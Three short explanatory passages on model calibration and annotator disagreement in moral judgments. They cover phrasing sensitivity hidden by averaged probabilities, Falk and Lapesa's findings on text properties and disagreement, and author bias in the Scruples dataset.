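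A model's average probability can match people's judgments even when its individual answers depend on wording. Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong however the question is phrased, and a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 for half the phrasings and 0.3 for the other half. Its average of 0.6 matches the share of people exactly, but each answer is off by 30 percentage points. Applying the entropy split over phrasings gives 0.30 bits of mutual information between the answer and the phrasing. A posterior over weights could fail to reveal any of this sensitivity, because every sampled network might respond to the wording in the same way.

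People's answers depend on the text as well. Falk and Lapesa found that properties such as length, complexity and emotional tone explained about 18% of the variation in annotators' disagreement on tweets, 10% on Reddit posts and 3% on arguments. For the arguments, longer texts were associated with more disagreement among people and more uncertainty in models trained to reproduce that disagreement, but with less uncertainty in models trained on majority labels.

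In *Scruples*, the person who asks for a verdict also writes the story, which may be one reason voters blamed the other person almost twice as often as the writer. A network trained on these votes learns how readers judge such accounts, and the other person's account of the same event might have received different votes.
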